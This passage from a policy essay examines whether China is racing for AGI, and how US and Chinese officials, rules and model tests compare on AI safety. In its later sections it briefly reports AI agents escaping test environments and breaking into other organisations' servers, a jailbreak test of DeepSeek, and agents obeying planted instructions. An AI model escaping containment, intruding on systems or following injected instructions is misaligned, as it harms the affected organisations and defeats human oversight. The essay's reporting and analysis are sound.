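The critics' most important argument is that the race framing can become self-fulfilling. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, introducing a collection of essays on the subject, warned that the framing's power lies more in this ability than in its accuracy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that if Washington races, Beijing may conclude that it must race too to avoid domination, and may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was never possible.

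They make the argument with a simple game. The table gives the payoffs they assign to one player, here the United States, and higher numbers are better. The original figures describe the situation as advocates of racing see it.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3 | 0 |
| United States races | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

The original figures form a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States does better by racing whatever China does, although both countries would prefer that neither raced (3 each) than that both did (2 each). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 2 to 1 because a race makes war and loss of control more likely, and lower the 4 for racing alone to 3 because a lead might not bring decisive advantage. With these changes, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

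That is true only in the strictest sense. With the lowered figures, racing is exactly as good as restraint if China holds back, and remains better if China races. An American president who could not affect China's choice should therefore race if there were any chance that China would. The result would change if a race between the two were worse for America than losing, a possibility the paper mentions but sets aside. Otherwise, the case for restraint depends entirely on the claim that Washington's choice affects Beijing's.

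Much depends on that. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese crash program would do 100 units of harm to the United States and an American program would cut that harm to 50.

| | Chance of a Chinese program | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No American program | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| American program, strong Chinese reaction | 70% | 50 | 35 |
| American program, weak Chinese reaction | 30% | 50 | 15 |

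The American program halves the harm, so it is worth having as long as it less than doubles the chance of a Chinese program, which here means keeping that chance below 40 percent. If the chance was already above 50 percent, it could not double, and the American program would reduce expected harm however angrily Beijing reacted. The claim that China is not racing matters so much to the critics because someone who thinks a Chinese program is already probable has little reason to worry about provoking one.

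The example favors the advocates by leaving out any harm from the American program. If an accident or a loss of control in that program caused 10 units of harm, even the weak reaction would leave the United States worse off, with 25 units of harm rather than 20. The example also assumes that a lead would halve the harm. Gwern's essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges advocates on this point by asking what America has won if it gets AGI a year or two before China and then stands by while China catches up.

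### How Beijing has reacted so far

There is some evidence of Chinese reactions, though little of it concerns AGI. The clearest case is Beijing's extra spending on chips after the export controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's "escalatory response" as a snowball effect. It expects a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait, which would be dangerous but different from a crash program. Chinese writers on military AI treat the United States as both a rival and a model, and American success makes them anxious and more ambitious for their own forces.

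Samm Sacks gave Transformer an example from the summer of 2025, when she was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference. The White House had just released its AI Action Plan, which begins by describing "a race to achieve global dominance." A Chinese participant remarked that this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, and the speaker may have had reasons to blame Washington. But American language could plausibly affect Chinese policy this way, by weakening the people there who want caution.

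The American reaction is the easiest to document. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that President Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO," an executive order on AI that Trump had revoked the day R1 was released. Sacks almost immediately used a Chinese company's success to argue for fewer American rules. Chinese officials could presumably reason the same way about an American success.

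The commissioners called for a Manhattan Project in November 2024, and Beijing has not visibly responded with one of its own. This is mild evidence that rhetoric alone does not provoke a crash program. But Washington did not build the project either, so nobody has yet observed how Beijing would react to an actual program, which is the reaction that matters most in the example.

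## Does Beijing seek AGI and dominance?

When an advocate says that China wants to dominate AI, the sentence may carry any of four claims:

- Beijing wants China to have the world's leading AI industry.
- It wants AI to give its armed forces an advantage.
- It is running a state effort to reach AGI before anyone else.
- It wants AI in order to dominate other states.

Official plans can largely settle whether Beijing wants a leading AI industry, because a government has to tell companies what it wants them to build. Doctrine and procurement help test the claim about its military aims. A state effort to reach AGI would leave traces in budgets, the location of chips and the movements of scientists, even if no official mentioned it. The claim that Beijing seeks to dominate other states is the hardest to test, since it concerns what Beijing would do with a lead it does not have. Advocates often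 prove that Beijing wants a leading industry and then write as if they had also proved the claims about military aims, AGI and dominance.

### A leading industry by 2030

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan's goal for 2030, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is that Chinese AI "should achieve world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation center." The cabinet also set minimum targets for the size of the industry.

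| By | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The core industry is, roughly, the companies that sell AI, and the related industries are those whose growth it drives. The 2030 target for the core industry was worth about $150 billion at the time. The planners expected ten times as much from the related industries and wrote about them at length. The plan includes smart fisheries and parcel sorting, which people who know it only from American testimony might not expect.

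The planners called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. They also admitted that the country lacked major original results in theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

Xi Jinping returned to the subject on April 25, 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. In the state news agency's summary, which appears in English in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi explains what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI." The translation in Sinocism's *April Politburo study session* is milder, with "seize the initiative and gain the advantage." The state-run *China Daily* used "competitive edge" in *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025). "Superiority" sounds more military than the commercial "competitive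 edge." State media have an interest in the softer English, but in every version Xi wants China to be ahead.

According to the rest of the summary, he told officials to pursue this goal by using the state's power to mobilize resources, mastering high-end chips and basic software, and being "strongly oriented toward applications." Companies were to lead the work. The summary does not use the term AGI.

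In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), its instructions for the "AI+" initiative, a program to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants AI agents, new smart devices and similar applications to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets concern how widely AI is used, and a government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power by 2028 would be unlikely to plan around them.

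In March 2026 the head of China's planning agency projected that AI-related industry would produce more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina newsletter, 2026). The cabinet had set the same figure for related industries almost nine years earlier. The evidence that Beijing wants a leading AI industry is very strong.

### Military advantage

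In the 2017 plan's section on "military-civilian integration," the cabinet asked for AI to support command decisions, war games and weapons. The Chinese army is now preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI helps its forces find targets and make decisions faster than an enemy can. The defense publisher Janes reports that this shift is a priority in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that faster decisions could change the balance in a war over Taiwan.

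Research on what the army wants to buy supports the same conclusion. In the 2020 contracts that the US-China commissioners cited, only 4 percent of the army's AI purchases were for command and control. Mahmood (2026), in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, summarized a newer CSET study, published in February 2026, for a House committee. In that study, command and control comes first among the things the army wants, which also include systems to find American naval forces "on and under the sea." The two studies measured different things, so they don't prove a shift, but command and control no longer looks like a marginal interest.

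China's search for submarines is relevant because Aschenbrenner's account of how a disarming strike becomes possible begins with better sensors. But the Chinese navy also has a more ordinary reason to look for American submarines, which it would face in a war over Taiwan, and sensors that find them need not involve AGI.

The evidence that Beijing wants military advantage from AI is strong. There is similar evidence about Washington, where Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy in January 2026.

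### Half a sentence about general AI

The National People's Congress adopted the new Five-Year Plan in March 2026. The plan encourages work on agents, robots and other techniques, then includes a clause about exploring paths for developing 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

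Whether the plan mentions AGI depends on the word *tongyong*, which means "general-purpose" or "in common use." The whole phrase can mean AGI, or just AI that does many jobs instead of one, as ChatGPT already does. In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant preferred the more modest reading and pointed out that the term has been in Chinese plans since 2017. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan includes research on "data-driven common AI data models and theories," where "common" is probably *tongyong*. If so, the characters translated as "common AI" in 2017 were being translated as "AGI" by 2026, when Americans were looking for mentions of AGI.

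The verb matters too because, as aisafetychina observes, a government that is "exploring" paths has not picked one or set a date. The person who started the online discussion thought that officials who gave the most important invention in history half a sentence in 140 pages probably did not understand what it was.

Another passage in the plan commits more plainly to general intelligence than the clause usually quoted. Euclera's English translation, *15th Five-Year Plan 2026-2030*, includes a list of frontier science projects. Under AI, the plan calls for better chips, software and model designs, and for research into how models reach their decisions. Under brain science, it calls for researchers to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system." But that phrase comes at the end of an item about brain disease and neural activity, in a list that also includes deep-sea drilling.

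Readers of the plan disagree about its tone. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the language on AI "remarkably subdued." German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds a preference for broad use over an exclusive focus on the frontier. Before the plan was adopted, Arcesati wrote in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that Beijing would "bet big" on AI, above all on robots and similar systems. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) says China has pledged "extraordinary measures" to support its bid to lead in AI and other fields. In Euclera's translation, the drafters promise such measures for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other priorities. They do not name AI among these, though it depends on chips.

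The state does support research on general AI. The World Robot Conference's brochure *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) describes the career of Zhu Songchun, a computer vision researcher who had taught at UCLA. He returned to China in September 2020 to found the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and later set up special classes at Peking and Tsinghua universities. In 2023 the institute and Peking University created a national key laboratory for general AI, and the education ministry backed a training program Zhu had started. In 2024 his team presented Tong Tong, a virtual little girl, which it calls the world's first general intelligent agent.

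Zhu evidently wants more than a versatile chatbot, so the Chinese state does have some interest in AGI. But a government can pay for an institute, a laboratory and some classes without being in a race. Burnham and Fixler (2025), in *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons*, praise China for this sort of patience. They think the project's lessons are about talent and steady research funding, whereas the commissioners who invoked it wanted a crash program.

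### Money, chips and passports

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of about $160 billion each. That average is about nine times Alibaba's planned yearly spending. Beijing has a new $138 billion venture fund, with robots among its main targets. Even if officials put the whole fund into frontier AI in a single year, that would be about a fifth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026.

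The gap in computing power is just as large. Mahmood cites an April 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that all Chinese owners of AI computing power together have a fifth as much as Google. In August, China Electronics News (2026) still listed a shortage of computing power among the industry's problems.

These figures are better evidence of what China can do than of what it wants. American export controls keep the best chips out of China, so it may be racing even if it is behind. Beijing's actions when it has a choice are more useful evidence of its aims.

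Washington had agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200 chip, but Graylin reports that Chinese companies also needed Beijing's approval to order it, and that remarks by Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, suggested Nvidia had sold none in China by the spring of 2026. Chinese officials have also pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. If Beijing expected AGI to be decisive within two or three years, it would surely have let companies buy every H200 they could get. Its policies make sense if it wants an independent chip industry in the 2030s and will accept slower progress until then.

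Beijing also has not visibly gathered its scarce chips in one place since the commissioners wrote. Remler counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, and Caixin Global reported in March 2026 that Chinese companies had made seven of the world's 28 strongest language models. These companies could hardly have kept building such strong models if a single state project had taken the best chips.

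The Five-Year Plan does continue work on a national computing network like the one the commissioners described, with standards for "computing resource pooling" and a platform to monitor and schedule computing power across the country. The likely purpose is still wider use, but the platform would also help officials find and commandeer chips if they wanted to. Training a leading model on chips spread across the country would be harder than training it on chips that sit close together.

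Travel limits are harder to interpret. DeepSeek reportedly made some employees hand in their passports. That would fit a secret AGI project, but it would also fit officials' fear that foreign companies would poach the staff or that foreign police would arrest them, as Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at Washington's request. Limits at one company are weak evidence of such a project. A travel ban on the best researchers at every rival lab would be much stronger evidence, especially if those researchers also stopped publishing.

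### Two witnesses in April 2026

Chan and Mahmood both appeared at the House Select Committee on the CCP's April 16, 2026 hearing, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge." Chan testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology throughout the economy. Mahmood, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, spoke of "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030."

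Chan states his claim about AGI more confidently than his evidence supports. The sentence's only link is to an IBM page defining the term. In the next sentence he links to translations of the 2017 plan and the AI+ initiative. These are good evidence of officials' goals, but they can show that something is not a goal only by omitting it. Chan also cites the Five-Year Plan, then a month old, on robots and chips, but he does not mention its clause on general AI. He may have thought the clause unimportant, perhaps rightly, but it was the obvious objection to his claim, and he should have told the committee about it.

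Mahmood's testimony has many more footnotes, but some of them do not support his claims. His strongest claim about Beijing's aims is that the Party hopes for "world dominance in artificial intelligence by 2030," which he attributes to the American intelligence agencies' threat assessment of March 2026. The agencies may have secret evidence, so their judgment deserves some weight. But even in Mahmood's paraphrase, the goal is dominance in a technology, and the State Council had already published the 2030 date in 2017.

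He predicts that China will "likely turn to more desperate measures," perhaps including nationalization of its AI industry, and he offers three early steps in that direction:

- Data centers get cheap electricity. The headline of the article he cites gives the purpose as promoting Chinese chips.
- Cities hand out vouchers for computing power, as the commissioners had already reported. The headline of his source says that they go to small companies, which is hardly centralization.
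- SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, is mostly state-owned. This is a real precedent for state control, though in chipmaking.

Mahmood also told the committee that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons "powered by Chinese AI technology," but the *Washington Post* headline in his footnote is about Chinese firms marketing intelligence on those forces. He relied on Harris and Harris and their unnamed insiders for his claims about the theft of model weights, and he praised Situational Awareness for its foresight. He thus brought claims from the race texts of 2024 and 2025 back to Congress as evidence. He also cited Linwei Ding's espionage convictions, which the judge overturned four months later.

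Still, the witnesses barely disagree about whether a state race to AGI is under way. Mahmood describes Chinese computing power and talent as "spread between organizations" and writes that an ambitious Party "could take steps" to centralize, but he does not claim that Beijing has a central AGI project.

### The best case for a race

The strongest argument that the race has begun starts with China's companies. Chan acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of trying to achieve AGI. Remler points out that a 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and argues that no company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party. If he is right, Beijing does not need its own AGI project, because it could let the companies compete and take over whichever one got close to AGI.

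Graylin thinks that Chinese labs spend most of their energy competing with one another for customers, but he grants that the state can direct them when it believes vital interests are at stake. He also says that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If the Party had been managing a race to AGI, it would presumably have followed DeepSeek, China's leading lab, more closely.

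The argument from secrecy has become stronger. Chan himself calls the drive for self-sufficiency in chips "Manhattan Project-like." Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, which is used to make the most advanced chips. Until then, only the Dutch company ASML had produced such machines. An AGI project would need these chips, so an advocate can describe the drive for self-sufficiency as the first stage of one. Its history suggests a different motive, since China founded its two largest chip foundries by 2000, long before anyone was racing to build language models, and Chan attributes the recent acceleration to American export controls. Still, the prototype shows that Beijing can mobilize scientists for a hard technical goal. Rendall and colleagues are right to say only that China is not obviously racing "at any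 rate in public."

Beijing can also change course quickly, which is the most persuasive part of Mahmood's warning. It defended its zero-Covid policy for almost three years and then abandoned most of it within weeks in December 2022. If it suddenly decided to centralize AI, the project might still succeed with a fifth of Google's computing power, because Google uses much of its own to serve customers and a state project could use all of it for research.

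There is only weak evidence that Beijing is running a state effort to reach AGI first, and its handling of the H200 is fairly good evidence that it isn't. The chance that it will start one later is harder to dismiss. Outsiders could watch for the following events, though each might have another explanation.

| Event | What else might explain it |
|---|---|
| Officials order companies to give up their best chips, or gather a large share of the country's supply at one site | A military project that does not involve AGI |
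| Beijing drops its limits on American chips and buys all it can | A trade deal, or trouble at Chinese chipmakers |
| The leading labs all stop releasing models and papers | Commercial secrecy; Alibaba is already debating whether free models cost it revenue |
| Senior researchers leave rival companies for a single institute | A merger, or an ordinary national laboratory |
| Officials give general AI a budget and a deadline | They mean general-purpose AI |

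The order to give up chips would be the strongest sign, because companies would resist it and the state would need a strong reason to insist. Scientists have also given away a secret project before by suddenly ceasing to publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. In the spring of 2026, Chinese labs were still publishing detailed papers with their major models.

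### Dominance over other states

Remler makes a more serious case that the Party has global aims than Aschenbrenner did by listing its crimes. The Party defines its core interests as sovereignty, security and development, and Remler argues that it cannot secure any of them by acting only at home. He reasons that it cannot take Taiwan unless it can deter or defeat the United States, and cannot develop freely unless it escapes American pressure. It must also stop foreigners from undermining its legitimacy, an aim that he believes "cannot coexist with a U.S.-led international order."

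Remler's argument depends most on his point about legitimacy, which is also the least secure. The Party has lived with an American-led order since the 1970s and grew rich under it. Remler could answer that it was too weak to do anything else. But even if we accept his whole argument, it shows only that the Chinese government wants to keep American forces away from its coast and foreign critics quiet, which it could want without seeking to control distant countries such as Brazil.

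Remler also worries that other countries may build their software on Chinese models, which are cheap and often free to download, and so give the Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger." He may be right about the danger, but if it would exist regardless of Beijing's aims, it isn't evidence of them. Downloadable models are also an awkward means of control because, as Graylin notes, a Chinese lab cannot track in detail how people use a model on their own machines.

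Advocates could quote a few phrases from the official texts, such as Xi's "superiority" and the Five-Year Plan's goal of "a dominant position of technological development" (Euclera's translation). Neither phrase describes what China would do to other countries from that position, and a government with aggressive plans would probably not publish them. So the claim still rests on inference from China's record and incentives.

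That inference is reasonable for Taiwan and the surrounding seas. It is also reasonable to expect Beijing to exploit foreign dependence on its technology, since it exploited dependence on its rare earths during the 2025 trade dispute. The evidence that it wants AI in order to dominate other states in general is weak. The evidence is weaker still for the claim in Situational Awareness that the Party would use superintelligence to do this, because by 2026 Beijing had made no visible attempt to build one.

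## Is Beijing indifferent to AI safety?

Aschenbrenner fears that Beijing would be reckless if it did try to build superintelligence. China, he writes, "might not have the same caution slowing it down that the US will." He imagines Chinese spies stealing an American system that can do AI research, just before it sets off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The Party "may well try to race through an intelligence explosion as fast as possible" and skip every precaution a responsible American project would hope to take. In this scenario, the Americans would have to race too, and would lose the time they needed to make their own system safe.

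Aschenbrenner hedges with "may well" and "might", which is fair for a guess. He reasons from incentives that if a lead of months could decide everything, a government in a hurry would skip the tests. He cites no Chinese rule, speech or accident. Washington would face the same incentive, as he more or less admits when he says an American lead of only a month or two would leave "no room at all to get safety right." He also compares what the Party might do with what a responsible American project would *hope* to do, which favors the Americans.

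The other race texts add little. Clark told Congress that Americans could manage dangerous AI at home but not in China, and Lehane took DeepSeek's weak safeguards as a sign of what the Party wants. Wang's letter to President Trump does not mention Chinese attitudes to safety. In Obsolete, Lovely wrote that the commissioners' 2024 report contained "remarkably little analysis about China's AI intentions." The commissioners thought that China's tests for chatbots might slow its companies down, while Aschenbrenner fears that Beijing would abandon caution. Both could be right, because they mean different kinds of safety.

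### Three meanings of *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, and translators have to choose between them. When Chinese officials talk about AI *anquan*, they may mean any of three things:

- Control of political content, such as stopping a chatbot from criticizing the Party.
- Protection against misuse and accidents, such as fraud, hacking or a faulty system in a power station.
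- Prevention of loss of human control, where an AI system pursues its own goals and people cannot stop it.

Aschenbrenner's claim is mainly about losing control of AI. Evidence that Beijing censors chatbots barely helps in judging it, because a company can train a model never to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre without learning whether the model would deceive its developers.

The same Chinese word can be translated as "safety" or "security," and either choice can mislead. In September 2026 the State Security Minister, Chen Yixin, called for China to strengthen AI security across the board. He was worried that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could threaten Chinese infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). If a translator had written "safety," an American reader might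 have thought the head of China's main spy agency was worried about rogue AI.

### What the leadership has said

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets policy for years ahead. Its decision called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" in a section on public security and public safety. An expert told China Media Project that no document at this level had referred so directly to AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than safe content. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, called the decision "the clearest indication we've seen" that such concerns had reached the top of the Party and that its leaders meant to act on them. Aschenbrenner had published his essays a month earlier, but the commissioners reported in November and could have known about the decision.

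The decision did not explain what the new system would do, and the expert said this was still open to debate. Sheehan (2024) was also more guarded in a longer piece, *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, writing that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

Officials soon became more specific. In September 2024 a group working under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a safety framework. Its drafters wrote that they could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times reports that the 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first, which is close to what Aschenbrenner fears. An expert commentary on the regulator's website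 said that a new principle in the framework was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that a new roadmap for technical standards showed growing concern about loss of control and about people abusing open-source models. In July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control."

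The November 2026 *Qiushi* essay, signed Qing Yuan, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on deepfakes, attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan does not ask anyone to slow down and wants governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment. Still, the editors kept the sentence in a shorter version they posted on the journal's website eleven days later. They probably would not have repeated it if it had annoyed their superiors.

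Such warnings are also useful as propaganda. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website explained the problem rather well by retelling the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI that is told to make paper clips and, without any malice, uses up the whole Earth to do it. He then blamed the United States, which he said pays little attention to safety, and cited the break-in as proof. The advocates make the same claim about China, and one incident at one company is weak evidence for his version.

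Some collections of Chinese warnings quote both officials and people who do not speak for the government. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council about "the risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind." MIRI campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs. Zeng's speech shows that Chinese officials can hear this argument from their own scientists, but not that they accept it.

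The official texts show that Beijing has considered the risk of losing control of AI. They are much weaker evidence that it would accept a delay in AI development to prevent this, because a government can issue a warning without giving anything up.

### Which rules bind, and whom

Binding rules that burden companies are better evidence of a government's priorities than speeches are, and China adopted such rules early. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, credited Beijing with leading the way in AI regulation, including rules for algorithms and chatbots. The rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. Companies must keep out content that threatens the state, and they also have duties on privacy and discrimination. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

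These rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt systems that a company develops but does not release. The intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner describes would begin inside a laboratory, before any release, so China's strictest AI rules would not apply to it.

| Measure | Kind of safety | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules, August 2023 | Mostly political content | Binding on services open to the public |
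| Safety frameworks, September 2024 and 2025 | All three, including loss of control | Guidance |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law, October 2025 | Mostly misuse and accidents | Law, but its AI article sets only general aims for the state |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Misuse, accidents and some loss of control | Official guidelines |
| Planning agency's promise, November 2026 | Potentially all three | Not yet law |

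The newsletter AI Safety in China notes that the October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law was the first since the law took effect in 2017. Lawmakers added an article on AI that promised better monitoring of risks and stronger oversight. In the same article, they promised support for research, data and computing power.

The guidelines on agents are more practical. They tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and they leave the final decision with the user. They also list "operational loss of control" as a risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. That sounds more like an agent going wrong during a task than one seizing power, though a company that could reliably stop the first would be better prepared for the second.

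At a press conference on November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster AI legislation, with safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers would have to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), an article on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网). "Whole life cycle" could be important because it ought to include development inside the laboratory, which the 2023 rules leave out. Wang also promised transition periods to lighten the burden on companies, and "sandboxes" where they can test new products under looser rules.

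Beijing has promised an AI law before. The State Council listed one in its legislative plan for 2023. The planning agency called for AI legislation in its report to the legislature in March 2026, as aisafetychina noted. In July its spokesman promised to speed up an AI law, and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily (TMTPost). A general law is harder to write than rules for chatbots, and the United States has not passed one either. But Beijing regulated chatbots within nine months and has spent more than three years on a general law, so it evidently finds political content more urgent.

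Seventeen Chinese companies have also endorsed a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to a newsletter reposted by Longterm Wiki. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the launch a pivotal moment but sees substantial challenges for the association at home. Neither the commitments nor the association gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous project.

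On misuse, the advocates can point to Beijing's active encouragement of open-source models. Its own experts list the abuse of these models among their main concerns, yet Wang Ruomeng said China would go on encouraging open development. Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of downloads worldwide over the past year, against 15.8 percent for American ones, according to figures from MIT and Hugging Face that 凤凰网 cites. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it or make them keep its safeguards. Beijing knows about this risk and has accepted it for the sake of its industry.

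### Chinese models under test

The clearest comparison of safeguards comes from the U.S. Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested DeepSeek's models against American ones in September 2025. When the testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their tasks. The Commerce Department presented the results as a triumph for American AI, so it was not a neutral judge, but bias alone is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

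These results are over a year old and concern one company. They also measure resistance to misuse, not whether a model would escape its developers. Weak restrictions can also help defenders. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done, because the more restricted American models had proved less useful.

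In a broader comparison in December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, graded eight companies on their safety practices and put some American companies level with Chinese ones.

| Company | Country | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C |
| xAI | United States | D |
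| Z.ai | China | D |
| Meta | United States | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- |

The three companies with the highest grades are all American or American-owned, and no Chinese company does well. But xAI and Meta also do badly, so the grades don't show that Chinese developers are uniquely careless. The grades also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a Chinese company that tested its models carefully but published nothing about it would score badly.

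Testers have lost control of models from both countries. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 evaluations and found three cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' systems. We can't judge which country is more careful by counting such cases, because companies that look hard and publish what they find will seem worse than those that do neither. Who found and reported the incidents may be better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their own, while British testers caught Kimi K3. It would be a real change if Chinese companies started publishing similar reports under the planning agency's new rules.

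These tests all assess companies, and a company may be careless about safety even if the Party is not. But officials already require developers to prepare tens of thousands of questions to check a chatbot's answers. They could require equally thorough tests against jailbreaking, and DeepSeek's results suggest that they had not done so by late 2025.

### Washington under the same pressure

Aschenbrenner's argument that Beijing would be the more dangerous winner requires it to be less careful than Washington in the same race, and Washington's recent record does not help him. Abiri writes that President Trump has dismissed AI safeguards as threats to American technological leadership. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that too many rules for AI "could kill a transformative industry." Rendall and colleagues add that the federal government dismissed most of its AI specialists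 early that year, including some who worked on safety. They conclude that the administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intended. California has done more, with a 2025 law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. So far, some American companies and states have been more cautious than the federal government, which would run Aschenbrenner's project.

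Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump dismissed the warnings to protect the American lead, and the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic, according to headlines in *The Straits Times*.

Some of the advocates expect any government, not just China's, to accept serious risks in a race. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, warns that a race could push officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was to fall behind. It cites as a precedent "Better dead than Red," a slogan used by Western anti-communists during the Cold War.

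One reason to expect the Party to behave differently from Washington is that it does not tolerate any organization in China that it cannot command. It therefore has a selfish motive to fear a machine that nobody can command, even if all its official statements about the good of humanity are insincere. This motive may not outweigh its fear of an American superintelligence, but it is a reason to doubt that the Party would be indifferent to AI safety.

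However, the Party punishes people who deliver bad news in public. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about a new virus. An engineer in a Chinese laboratory who noticed that a model was deceiving its developers could not safely go to a newspaper, so he would have to hope that his superiors would listen. An American engineer could talk to reporters or to Congress, though he might lose his job. China's leaders could therefore sincerely fear losing control of AI and still be slow to learn that it was happening. This is a stronger argument than Aschenbrenner's for expecting a Chinese project to be more dangerous, and it does not assume that the Party is careless.

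## Would Beijing keep an AI agreement?

If China's leaders fear losing control of AI, they might welcome an agreement for both countries to slow down. Advocates of racing reply that Beijing's signature would be worthless, and they give two arguments that they seldom separate. The bad-faith argument is that the Party breaks its word. The breakout argument is that no government could safely keep such an agreement, because a country that got away with cheating would win everything.

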